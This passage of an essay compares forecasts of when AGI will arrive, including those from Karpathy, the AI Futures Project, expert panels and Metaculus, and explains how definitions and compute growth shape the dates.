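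If that breakthrough were the only obstacle, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 would imply a rate of about 0.22 a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance by the end of 2030 would be 68%. Khoja's 80% therefore implies the breakthrough becomes more likely each year, which is reasonable if companies keep putting more people and compute into the problem. His definition leaves out physical skill, so slow progress in robotics wouldn't delay his date.

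Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, said in the same month that AGI was about a decade away. He told Patel that he meant a system able to do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, although he mostly had knowledge work in mind. He thought agents still lacked continual learning, were poor at using computers and needed better handling of images and sound. But he considered these problems solvable, and based the date largely on his experience of how long such problems take to solve.

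Khoja and Karpathy named some of the same gaps and both thought researchers could close them, but they disagreed about how fast. For an even chance of finding two needed ideas within Karpathy's ten years, researchers would have to find them at a rate of about 0.17 a year, close to the rate in the invented example. Agents have become much better at using computers since he gave that estimate, which weakens one of his reasons for it.

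### The AI Futures Project

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project publish the most detailed account of how their dates change. They are best known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and news reports often give 2027 as the year they expected AGI at the time. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were later. For example, if 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably come later.

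*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave new dates for an "automated coder", defined as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

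By August the forecasters had serious doubts about this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up and estimated how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if engineers work three times as fast, the remainder is 2, and when it doubles to 4, they work five times as fast.

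Their largest change came after METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance of this happening before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027. That is a higher standard than AGI, which only has to match a capable human.

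Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives about the same figure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then projected the speed-up in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
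|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Running the full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

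Most of the methods depend on recent data from one company, so the apparent consistency of their dates isn't independent confirmation. When other companies' models are included, METR's figure is 1.4, and the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the lower figure would hardly have surprised him. The forecasters also published quickly, warned of possible errors, and couldn't firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

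Their dates also depend on the assumption that research taste improves along a trend. In the typical run of the full model, AI's taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. METR's tests suggest otherwise, since its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. However, those tests covered public models, and Anthropic's best models are unreleased. People who think AGI needs a new approach would add that recognizing a new way of learning takes judgement that no benchmark trend measures. If they are right, AI could take over most research on present methods in 2027 and still be years from AGI.

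Some people take the evidence seriously but give it less weight. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Panels and forecasting sites

Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have an excellent record on other questions. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance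 of such agreement by 2050, which is half of the 80%.

The definition partly explains these dates. It requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single job that AI couldn't do would delay the date. The panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic came out. The institute has said elsewhere that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect these dates to move earlier, though experts could underestimate benchmark scores without underestimating how close AGI is.

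The effect of definitions is even clearer on the forecasting site Metaculus. In July 2026 its users' central forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker version has to pass tests that include a school mathematics exam, a conversation test and an old video game. The stronger one must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. Some of the four-year difference is therefore a forecast about robots, and is little evidence of whether language models need a new idea to match people at cognitive work.

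### Before about 2030 or much later

Some people think AGI is more likely to arrive either by about 2030 or much later than in between. In *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd argued that recent progress has come from rapid growth in compute and in the number of researchers, and that this growth can't continue at the same rate much beyond 2030. He argued that by then, either AI will be useful enough to pay for further growth and do much of the research itself, or progress will slow. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024.

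Compound growth explains why the slowdown could be so severe. If compute grows fourfold a year, it increases 256-fold in four years. If growth then fell to 40% a year, the next 256-fold increase would take more than 16 years. So if AGI needs just a little more compute than developers can afford in 2030, the wait is likely to be long.

This argument is much stronger for known methods than for missing ideas. In the invented example, with p at 0.5 and two ideas needed, the chance of AGI is 50% in the first four years. In the next four, new ideas alone would add 14 points if they kept arriving at 0.2 a year. They would add only 7 if slower growth in compute halved that rate because researchers could no longer test as many ideas at scale. The chance falls after 2030 in either case, but how far depends on how much compute researchers need to find a new idea. If Sutton's or LeCun's approach works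 and a small company can develop it on modest hardware, the limits on data centres give us little reason to expect a long delay if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030.
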